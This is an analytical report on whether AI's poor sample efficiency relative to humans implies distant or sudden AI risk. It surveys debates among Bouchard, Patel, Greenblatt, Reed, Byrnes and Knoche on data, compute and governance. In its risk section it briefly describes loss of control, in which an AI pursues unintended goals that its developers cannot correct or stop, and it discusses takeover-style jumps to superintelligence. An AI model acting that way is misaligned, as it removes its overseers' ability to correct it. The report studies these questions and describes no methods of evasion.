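# Does Poor Sample Efficiency in Current AI Say Anything About Risk From More Capable Systems?

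## What sample efficiency is, and how people argue from it to risk

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a set level of performance on a particular task, given what it already knows. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to compare training methods. It also comes up in arguments about AI risk, because current AI systems learn from far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime, and people disagree about what that implies for risk.

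The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that someone who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour will have taken in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that its biggest model trained on 33 trillion tokens in the first and largest part of its training, about 165,000 times as many. Below, "the gap" means the difference between how much data current systems train on and how much a person learns from.

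Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, sees the gap as a reason to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is far away, and puts the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Others agree that something is missing but find this alarming. They argue that if brains can learn from so little data, a much better learning method must exist, and whoever finds it might go from modest systems to very powerful ones with little warning. The essayist Samuel Knoche, who wrote *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, notes that both sides assume current algorithms lack something fundamental, yet reach opposite conclusions about risk. Knoche rejects that assumption and doubts that the missing ingredients will look very exotic compared with existing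 methods.

### How a model is made, and where the data enters

A language model starts as a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, hold random values. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the procedure maximises the average, over all the texts in the collection, of

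Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it. So every token is one small exercise in prediction, and this stage uses nearly all the data. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, pretraining took 15.1 trillion tokens. Another 1.9 trillion followed in "mid-training", which is the same exercise on more carefully chosen text.

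Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less data. The model sees instructions paired with good responses, and training raises the probability it gives to those responses. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for this. The gap is even larger for Olmo 3, a family of open models from 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion, less than one per cent of that.

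Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In the K2 Team's version, the model acts in an environment such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers differ on whether fine-tuning comes before or after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tunes its specialist models first, while the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first on its largest model and then used fine-tuning to fix the remaining problems.

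It is unclear what to count as data at this stage, because the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring them, while the model produces the attempts. Patel describes the process as a kind of synthetic data generation that uses computing power and a verifier to find good examples for the model to imitate. In a common method Patel reports, the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, so counting attempts instead of tasks makes the total hundreds to thousands of times larger. Patel adds that the model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution, or there is no success to reinforce, which is why companies also pay for so many human demonstrations. A similar problem arises in pretraining, where around 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's text are synthetic, and it is debatable whether to count machine-generated text together with text that people wrote.

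### What the number depends on

To put a number on sample efficiency, one has to specify the learner, the task, the target error and the learner's starting point. Let m(A, T, ε, P) be the smallest number of examples learner A needs to bring its error on task T down to ε, starting from prior P, which is whatever A assumes before it sees any data for T. Comparing a person with a machine means dividing one m by the other, and the result is uninterpretable unless T and ε are the same for both and each P is stated.

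Whether people or language models are more sample-efficient can depend on the task. The 33 trillion tokens are used to train a model to predict the next token, and language models passed people at that years ago. No amount of reading brings a person up to a modern model's accuracy, so the human m for this task is effectively infinite. People who make the comparison have in mind some other task, such as holding a sensible conversation or writing a working program, for which next-token prediction is a means. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls sample efficiency "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities" and gives examples as different as learning to drive, working out the rule of an abstract puzzle from two or three cases, and learning a new job. There is no reason to expect the ratio between human and model sample efficiency to be the same for all of them.

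The target skill matters in the same way. Twenty hours of practice may be enough for a teenager to pass a driving test, but a driverless taxi that carries passengers through snow has to meet a higher standard. Sample efficiency also varies among AI systems, since larger models generally need less data than smaller ones to predict text equally well.

A learner may also use more data than it needs. Sample efficiency is defined by the amount needed, but nearly every published figure for an AI system gives the amount used, and the developer may have had plenty of text and little reason to use less. The 165,000 is therefore a ratio of amounts used. The ratio of amounts needed could be much smaller, and it can't be calculated from a training report.

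### Where the counting starts

The prior is the item that people most often leave out, and leaving it out runs together three different quantities:

- the data a learner needs from a blank start, when it knows nothing at all;
- the data it has met over its whole lifetime, whatever it brought into the world with it;
- its marginal data need, which is the extra data an already trained learner needs to acquire one new skill.

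A language model's blank-start count and lifetime count are the same, because training begins from random parameters. The two counts differ for a person, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Nobody has ever observed a human learning from a blank start, and one of the main disagreements in this dispute is over how much this inheritance contributes to human sample efficiency.

Driving shows how much the choice matters. Patel gives a teenager about 20 hours of practice, but by the age of sixteen the teenager has also spent some 93,000 waking hours, at sixteen a day, watching objects move and learning what other people are likely to do. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* puts the experience of Waymo's driverless taxis at millions of hours. If the figure is two million, the ratio of machine to human hours is 100,000 to one counting only driving practice, and about 21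 to one counting the teenager's whole waking life. Patel includes the sixteen years and still puts the difference at three or four orders of magnitude at least, but that estimate covers Tesla's cars as well as Waymo's and implies a total of at least 90 million hours. Both calculations also treat hours driven as hours needed to learn to drive, though a fleet in daily service logs many hours that teach it nothing.

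Dividing a machine's training total by a teenager's practice hours is a mistake, because the first counts everything needed from a blank start and the second counts only what one more skill required. A gap remains, though, when Patel compares what each needs to learn one more skill. Even if pretraining is only the machine catching up with evolution, an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas each skill that AI companies want to add takes, by Patel's account, at least hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes. This is a better argument than the one from lifetime totals. Its weakness is that a pretrained model can also pick up some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (in-context learning). The extra data it needs for a new skill therefore looks tiny or huge depending on how it learns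 and how reliably it has to perform afterwards.

### What a prior is worth

A standard result in learning theory puts a number on the effect of the prior. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and the true rule is among them. It sees examples drawn at random, each with the correct answer attached, throws out every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong, and then adopts any one of the survivors. The number of examples that suffices is

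m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the maximum acceptable error rate on new examples from the same source, and δ is the maximum acceptable probability that an unlucky sample produces a rule with an error rate above ε.

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

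If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner wants to be right nine times in ten and accepts a one-in-twenty chance of falling short. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, ln|H| is about 69.3, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the learner needs 724 examples. With 2¹⁰ hypotheses, ln|H| is about 6.9 and the learner needs 100. Both learners discard hypotheses that fail, but the second needs fewer examples because it knew more at the outset. Each halving of the set of candidates reduces the number of examples needed by about seven.

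A difference in how much data two learners need doesn't by itself show whether one has a better way of learning or a better starting point. Someone who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that the second learner had a better algorithm. For the same reason, data needs alone can't show that the human advantage comes entirely from a better starting point.

A small H helps only if it contains the true rule. A learner whose 2¹⁰ hypotheses are all wrong will discard every one. A learner can avoid this by ruling nothing out in advance and trying rules in order of description length, shortest first. If a rule of fewer than ten bits fits a hundred examples, the learner can trust it to the same standard as before. If none does, the learner gathers more data and moves on to longer rules.

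The formula is a poor guide to how many examples a language model needs, because it gives a number that is always enough, which may be far more than a particular case requires. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters. If each could take any 16-bit value, the formula would give about 177 trillion examples for the same ε and δ, over five times the number of tokens the model trained on. Large networks evidently need fewer examples than this kind of counting predicts.

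### Two neighbouring ideas

Compute efficiency is how much arithmetic (compute) it takes to train or run a model that performs at a given level. It can improve while sample efficiency stays the same. The K2 Team trained two mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One used only a seventh as many parameters per token as the other, and so needed far less compute, but it performed nearly as well. A developer with little text and plenty of computers can also use more compute to make up for the lack of data, by training on the same text several times. Someone who complains that AI learns "inefficiently" could therefore mean that it needs too much data or too much compute.

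Generalisation is how well a learner applies what it has learned to cases unlike those in its training. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) ran a clean test of this in *LittleLearner*. They filtered web text down to what American elementary schools teach, which left 88 billion tokens, and trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on that alone. For each, they trained a matching model on unfiltered text. Larger models, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and examples in the prompt all improved performance on material within the curriculum, but none meaningfully improved it on material beyond. Yet 88 billion tokens is 440 times Patel's estimate for a whole childhood, so a shortage of text can hardly explain this. These are small models, and much larger ones might do better beyond the curriculum. Still, a system can generalise poorly despite ample data, so an argument about how much data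 a system has doesn't automatically apply to how well it generalises.

### From the gap to risk

This report considers three kinds of risk from systems more capable than today's. The first is loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. The second is misuse, where people use a capable system to cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a large cyberattack or making a weapon. The third is progress too fast to manage, where abilities grow faster than companies and governments can test them and respond. An argument that holds for one of these risks may not hold for another.

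Almost everyone who argues from sample efficiency to risk takes the same three steps, though they seldom write them all down:

1. The gap exists: on a fair count, AI systems need far more data than people do.
2. The gap shows that some further claim, X, is true of AI.
3. X makes one or more of these dangers nearer, more distant, larger or smaller.

The first step is a measurement, and it fails if the two sides of the comparison differ in task, target or starting point. The second step is a diagnosis. X might be that current methods can never produce general intelligence, that a far better method remains to be found, or merely that text was cheap and developers used a lot of it. As the hypothesis bound shows, a difference in the amount of data needed is, by itself, consistent with more than one diagnosis. The third step depends on the danger, because how quickly a system learns may have little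 bearing on the harm it can do with what it has already learned.

In Bouchard's argument, X is the claim that current systems lack general intelligence and that scaling them up will not supply it. X follows easily from the gap, because Bouchard takes general intelligence to require the ability to learn quickly and efficiently. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, which would have to show that a system without general intelligence in this demanding sense is not dangerous. Patel accepts the gap as fully as Bouchard does, and suspects that people and current models are on different curves altogether, but does not conclude that powerful AI must be far off. Developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient", in Patel's phrase, when they can spread the cost of one training run across billions of uses. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn this inefficiently could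 still do the research needed to fix the problem.

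## The case that data hunger makes dangerous AI a distant prospect

The sample efficiency gap implies that dangerous AI is far off only if the gap is real, it will last, and a system would have to close it before it could do great harm. Yarrow Bouchard comes closest to defending all three claims. Patel argues forcefully for the first but is much less sure of the other two, and expects AI to have large economic effects either way.

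### Learning fast as the mark of intelligence

Bouchard defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, because the world keeps changing. A stock of slowly acquired skills doesn't qualify, however large. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after more than 2,500 times the practice a professional needs. Bouchard thinks a best-of-five match in one sitting favours the machine, but a best-of-hundred spread over a month would favour the human, who could study how the machine plays and exploit its weaknesses. When people say that someone can play StarCraft, they mean someone who could cope with a strategy nobody had tried before. Bouchard objects that claims about what AI "can do" leave out this ability to adapt.

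The last two steps of the argument are that nobody knows how to build such a learner and that more data and computing power can't make up for the lack of one. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning for language models. Scaling it up by as much again as companies already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. The data is also missing, because privacy keeps almost all psychotherapy sessions off the record, and few people have filmed high-stakes negotiations or the use of an obscure factory tool. If human trainees struggle with so few examples, a system that needs thousands of times as many has no chance.

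Ord's calculation rules out less than Bouchard suggests, because it covers only one way of improving AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 would now be enough to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If that is right, several years of progress are possible without extra electricity.

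Bouchard is also far more confident than the argument justifies. In November 2025 Bouchard lowered the forecast to well under one chance in 5,000 of AGI before the end of 2034. Yet Bouchard also says we have no idea when someone will overcome one obstacle, learning from video, which sounds like a reason for a wide spread of dates. Bouchard names four things that need fundamental progress: generalisation, data efficiency, learning from video, and continual learning (learning that carries on after a model's release). If each had a 12 per cent chance of being solved in time, and the four were independent, the chance of solving them all would be about one in 4,800. But they are surely not independent, since a better learning method would probably help with several at once.

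A commenter who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys about the future of AI, told Bouchard that the institute's panel gave a median probability of 23 per cent to a scenario in which AI can surpass the best human minds by 2030. The commenter's own answer had been perhaps 2 or 3 per cent, which is still at least 200 times Bouchard's figure. Bouchard wanted to see the survey before taking it into account.

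### Progress as the piling up of data

Patel reaches a similar diagnosis by looking at what AI companies buy. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, models have improved mainly because companies widened and improved the training data, and it isn't clear that the models have become much better at learning from a given amount of it. Patel points to the job listings of Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply such data. The listings seek people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write template market research, and workers in dozens of other narrow categories. The data-supply industry earns billions of dollars a year. Each skill has hundreds of experts and a huge number of practice runs behind it, and Patel likens the result to a Frankenstein's monster with "a billion grafts of carefully constructed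 examples sewn together".

Patel's other evidence is how quickly laggards catch up. The research group Epoch found that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel explains this by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. A laggard can collect those outputs through the rival's public interface, but not the rival's training tricks or architectural refinements. If the tricks were driving progress, Patel reasons, catching up would be harder.

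This is weaker evidence than the job listings. Distillation copies an ability however the leader acquired it, so a developer who copies the leader's answers benefits from the leader's methods without learning what they were. Methods also spread, for example through published papers and researchers who change employers. If skills are this easy to copy, data hunger gives little protection against misuse, because only the first developer needs the full amount of data to train a dangerous skill.

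Greenblatt disputes the role of the experts, and said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models would not be hugely different without the last two doublings of expert data. According to Greenblatt, the practice environments used in reinforcement learning are much better than in 2024, mostly because developers have learned which ones to build and because AI systems now do a lot of the building. Greenblatt put spending on computing at ten or twenty times spending on data. Patel replied that oil makes up only 1.5 per cent of GDP, yet the economy would halt at once without it. This is a good reply, because the price of an input doesn't show how much of the progress came from it, but the same point undercuts Patel's own appeal, moments earlier, to the nearly $2 billion that Google was reportedly paying for Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments.

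Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that should separate the contribution of data from that of method. They are training models with the best recipe from each year since 2019 on the data of 2026, and then with the best current recipe on the data of each earlier year. Even if the experiment clearly showed that data contributed more, part of the dispute would remain open, because Patel's argument depends on the gains coming from human experts in particular. Greenblatt pointed out that pretraining text has improved mainly because people learned to filter it better, and an AI system might do the research into filtering itself.

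In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Patel as believing that AI learns to do a thing only from examples of that thing, plus some modest recombination. A reader commenting on the post asks what the examples were for everything current AI can do. Presumably they were simpler and less abstract than the resulting abilities, so it matters a lot how much simpler they can be. If small skills combine freely, a model could do a job that nobody ever demonstrated to it from start to finish. Patel's claim implies slow progress only if the examples must closely resemble the final task, which needs to be measured skill by skill.

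### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the point about data further than Patel does. Reed thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work no record of the practice exists. The internet has plenty of description and advice about negotiating or running a company, but Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the big exception, because the code online is the work itself. According to Reed, better sample efficiency wouldn't help with the rest, since even a far more efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

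Reed doesn't think simulation can supply the missing data either, because AI researchers shut inside a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model had really improved at a task they had no access to. They would end up improving its scores on their own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Where success depends on what customers or voters want, the information doesn't exist until somebody tries something and sees how people respond. Reed therefore expects general superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, to come through slow and expensive deployment across the economy. Reed doesn't call superintelligence impossible, or expect the world to look normal in fifty years.

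The claim about sample efficiency seems too strong. A new human negotiator has no archive of recorded negotiations to study either, and learns from general knowledge, some advice and a few attempts. A machine that learned as efficiently could do the same once it had the job. So Reed's argument is about timing and about where the learning has to take place.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest reply on timing. Forethought accepts that today's methods are very data-hungry and that automating the whole economy with them would take an enormous amount of data, but a learner as efficient as a person would need far less. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share such recordings,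 since private data often keeps them ahead of competitors, but Forethought expects exclusive deals to overcome most of this reluctance.

Reed asks how a sealed-off laboratory could identify an efficient learning method without real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that a trained network is different from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method was used to master both games, and the transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images and sound. A laboratory could therefore develop a method on some digital tasks and check it on very different ones, plus a few real-world tasks. This argument is persuasive about learning methods in general, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the efficient one. Forethought also grants that data shortages might significantly delay the preceding stage, in which AI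 takes over AI research.

### Where Patel parts from Bouchard

Bouchard expects the valuations of AI companies to crash because the models can't do what investors are paying for. Patel concludes from the same companies' revenue that training models on common tasks is enormously valuable, even if they learn those tasks inefficiently. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, and could then work on only one project at a time, whereas a trained model can work on many at once. Patel's doubts concern jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day. Software engineering is one of them, and Patel would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

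Patel describes the companies' plan for the harder jobs as automating AI research and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Bouchard thinks this can't work because research changes too much for a system that can't adapt from a little data. On this view, any AI able to do the research would already have the breakthrough it was meant to find. Patel only doubted the plan, and his position has since shifted. In the August debate, his main worry was that a model trained to excel at AI research might still be unable to run a business or persuade a legislature, since nobody can reproduce those tasks in a training environment. Greenblatt replied that developers could train a model in many environments that reward learning during a task, and that this habit would carry over to other tasks. Introducing the episode, Patel says Greenblatt made "a pretty good case" that six years of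 progress could happen in one.

Patel does not treat the missing ability as permanently out of reach either. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compares today's models to a line of saxophone students who each get one session and leave notes for the next. No notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. Patel nonetheless thinks we should prepare for models that learn on the job, and warns that safety checks done once, before release, will make little sense for a model that changes daily. A reply to a critic on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, evidently written by Patel, calls the prospect of AI that combines human-like learning with the speed and coordination of digital minds "far scarier and wilder" than today's systems.

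### Whether danger waits for the gap to close

The easiest part of this case to defend is that the gap exists in some form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* comes closest to rebutting this, arguing that popular comparisons leave out what people already know. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Knoche criticises, agrees that comparing a teenager's hours behind the wheel with a driverless car's training data is "apples-and-oranges". Accounting for prior knowledge shrinks the most dramatic ratios but doesn't answer Patel's point about what it takes to teach a model each new skill.

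The weakest part of this case is the assumption that AI must close the gap in sample efficiency before it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Bouchard asked why, after trillions of tokens of output, no language model had produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. The question was meant to show how little such systems could do beyond their data, but its premise is now out of date. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts its author made that January. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task can be before AI fails at it half the time already looked too cautious. A few months later, AI was proving dozens of esoteric theorems. Models were still training on trillions of tokens throughout this period.

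Bouchard could answer that mathematics and programming are just two more skills learned inefficiently, which would be right under Bouchard's definition of general intelligence. But a system could then do original work in mathematics without general intelligence, so lacking it is not very reassuring. Greenblatt argued similarly on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI extremely good at research on chips, robots and AI itself could transform the world even if it was poor at politics. Patel compared this to someone who arrives in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns and does not need to understand Parliament.

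Reed makes an exception for programming, which Reed thinks has the richest data. Attackers need to understand code to break into computer systems, so a shortage of recorded negotiations does nothing to delay that danger. *The Goodhart Singularity* argues only against a sudden leap to superintelligence inside a data centre, and Reed acknowledges that most people who warn about AGI have other reasons for concern.

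## The case that data hunger warns of a sudden jump in ability

Steven Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models lack something essential that scaling won't supply, but draws a far more alarming conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the missing piece is a learning method we already know to be possible, because the human brain uses it. He expects that once somebody works it out, AI that uses it will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within about two years. He guesses that the method will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, but says nobody really knows.

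### A method that must exist

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that begins with random settings and can learn vision, language or engineering. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found, and that AI companies make up for not having it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

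The brain proves that such learning is possible, but not that the method is simple or very different from what we have. One commenter on the essay cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already revealed much of how the cortex works. Another, who has modelled deeper parts of the brain, suspects that the important differences are in those parts.

Byrnes thinks a far better method could exist even though nobody has found it with so much money at stake, because simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find, as wheels on suitcases did. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem that hard need not have an intricate solution, since many proofs took a lot of work to find and look elegant afterwards. He expects language models to help with the search only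 as other software tools do. Even if they found the method by themselves, he isn't sure he would care, because his concern is what happens afterwards.

Byrnes thinks the last stretch of research would be very short, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to develop human understanding for itself, much as AlphaZero had to discover good play, so it would look unimpressive until nearly everything worked. After that, developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and copy it. They could use chips that other people had bought for language models. Byrnes suggests they could train it with existing practice environments and the internet, especially YouTube. The jump wouldn't depend on AI improving itself, though self-improvement could make the jump faster.

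Ryan Greenblatt, replying in the comments, expects a clumsy version of the method to come first. Developers would run it on very large clusters of chips, perhaps combined with a language model, and it would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on home hardware. Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that it takes 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human's. He gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end data-centre chips will go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. But he gives about a 10 per cent chance that AI will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years of normal progress before it can fully automate AI research.

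Another objection is that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. Byrnes replies that a partial version might work but still be worse than existing language models at everything it does. This is a fair answer, but it implies that as language models improve, more of the new method's development could pass unnoticed, though its first impressive results would also arrive in a world that already had more capable AI.

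### The estimate of one gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI, thinking at human speed, will need only about one consumer gaming GPU, even to train it from scratch. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that runs most AI. Byrnes expects this training to use a thousand times less computation than language models were already using in 2022.

Byrnes's guess rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs. He told Knoche in June 2026 that sample efficiency is "not the main reason" for his low figure, though it isn't totally irrelevant. His essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives the calculation. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If each signal is equivalent to one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second.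 The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower. A laptop takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Copying the brain neuron by neuron would be wasteful in the same way, so he lowers the estimate by roughly another factor of 100, which he says he is "stating without justification". In 2023 he was 75 per cent confident that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent about three years making the method efficient. This estimate doesn't include the computing power needed for training.

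Byrnes extends his argument from running an AI to training one by pointing out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. He quotes an estimate by the writer Holden Karnofsky that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If the brain's ratio applied, anyone who could run the AI could also train it.

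Byrnes says training on a single GPU might take many months, but twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, which would keep an RTX 4090 busy for 24 years. He expects a hundredfold speed-up over a human childhood, partly from running many experiences in parallel, but that can't speed up a single chip that is already fully occupied. Most of the saving would have to come from the learner wasting less of its time than people do, or from the factor of 100 that Byrnes doesn't justify. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at around 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 to buy in 2025. That is beyond a gaming PC, but thousands of companies could afford it.

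Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books, but kept his overall forecast. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* calculates that a network with one parameter per synapse would need about 100,000 gigabytes, and that even a network a hundred times smaller, stored at two bits per parameter, would need 250. The RTX 5090, a newer gaming GPU, has 32 gigabytes. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take around a thousand GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Another reader, commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, objects that GPUs and brains work very differently here, since only a small share of synapses are active at any moment.

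### Doing things for which there are no examples

Byrnes thinks talk of "sample efficiency" often misleads, because people do things that nobody has done before, and it is hard to say how many samples a task should take when there are no examples of it. He told Greenblatt that people who expect language models to reach general intelligence picture them learning to run a restaurant through a research project, which no human owner has ever needed. Developers would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in.

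Greenblatt accepts that the difference is real but doubts that it matters much, because the result is the same if AI systems can quickly and cheaply gather the data and build the simulator themselves. Byrnes agrees that this would follow, but says that gathering the data is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist. Greenblatt adds that we can still compare how much people and machines learn from the same experience, as long as the task involves some learning. That seems right, and it means "sample efficiency" is still a usable term for most purposes. Byrnes has identified a separate ability, which is working out what to learn and how to learn it.

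His best example is language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, whereas a language model trained on text with no grammar would never produce grammar. A commenter answered with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which artificial agents in a shared environment began to use symbols with interpretable meanings, although their training data contained no language. Byrnes replied that those agents had nothing in common with language models, since they didn't learn by imitation. That is true, but they were still neural networks trained by known methods, so the experiment is some evidence that a wholly new kind of algorithm isn't needed.

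### Saving data by spending computing power

In the main reply to Byrnes, Knoche argues that learning from less data usually takes more computation. A learner can get more out of each real example by rehearsing it, imagining what would have happened otherwise, or generating variations on it, but all of these take extra computation. For instance, systems that practise inside a learned simulator of their environment (a world model) need far less real experience, but running the simulator takes computation.

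Making a network bigger also saves data, and here one can calculate the price. Researchers describe a language model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text, with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The computation needed for training grows roughly as N × D. Suppose that α and β are both 0.35, close to published values, and that a developer starts with the cheapest combination of N and D for some target loss, which makes the two fractions equal. Reaching the same loss with half the data then takes 2.5 times the parameters and 25 per cent more computation. With a quarter of the data, it takes 16 times the parameters and four times the computation. With less than about a seventh, no network is big enough.

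The brain may owe some of its efficiency to this trade-off, since it has about 150 trillion synapses and only a lifetime to learn in. But if the formula holds at anything near that scale, size can explain only part of why the brain needs thousands of times less data than current models. Knoche's candidates for the rest are mostly techniques that researchers already know, such as world models and continual learning, and most of them require more computation.

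Knoche describes an exception, a way of preparing a language model for pretraining that saves both data and computation, but expects such easy gains to run out. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a proposal by the essayist Gwern, suggests that very large networks might also save both if developers changed the parameters in unusually big steps during training. Such a network would perform poorly until close to the end of training, then make the sort of late jump that Byrnes fears. Gwern's proposal remains a hypothesis about how brains learn, though, while people have already tried the methods Knoche describes.

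Knoche concludes that training a general intelligence is unlikely to take less than a thousand times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide. The essay gives no calculation for this figure. In the comments, Byrnes concedes that it is coherent to think of the brain as an enormous language model that needs less data because it is so large, but he doesn't believe it. His reasons include that brains keep learning throughout life and that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. He also points out that a person replaying a memory or playing chess in their head is mostly not taking in anything new.

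This last point matters more than Byrnes suggests. If people learn efficiently by rehearsing in their heads, the brain does that rehearsing with its ordinary neurons, awake or asleep, so an estimate of everything the brain computes already includes it. Knoche's reply therefore defeats the inference that training could take little compute because people need little data, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second. Rejecting that estimate too would require arguing that a synapse does more computation than Byrnes allows. Knoche leans towards this view, citing a study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron closely. Byrnes would say that much of what the network imitated was irrelevant to thinking, like the physics inside a transistor.

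### What this means for limits on computing power

Governments can restrict dangerous AI by controlling computing power only if training it takes a lot of computing power. At present a few companies with giant data centres do the most advanced work, so there are few places to inspect. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. Monitoring the big data centres would then help only slightly. He also doesn't think governments could realistically stop researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results.

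Knoche expects controls on training to remain useful, but a thousand GPUs is not a high barrier. A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022. A rule that applied only to training runs of GPT-4's size or larger would not cover such a run. Knoche's figure of a thousand GPUs is a minimum, and the true requirement may be far higher, but controls designed for today's largest projects might have to cover much smaller ones.

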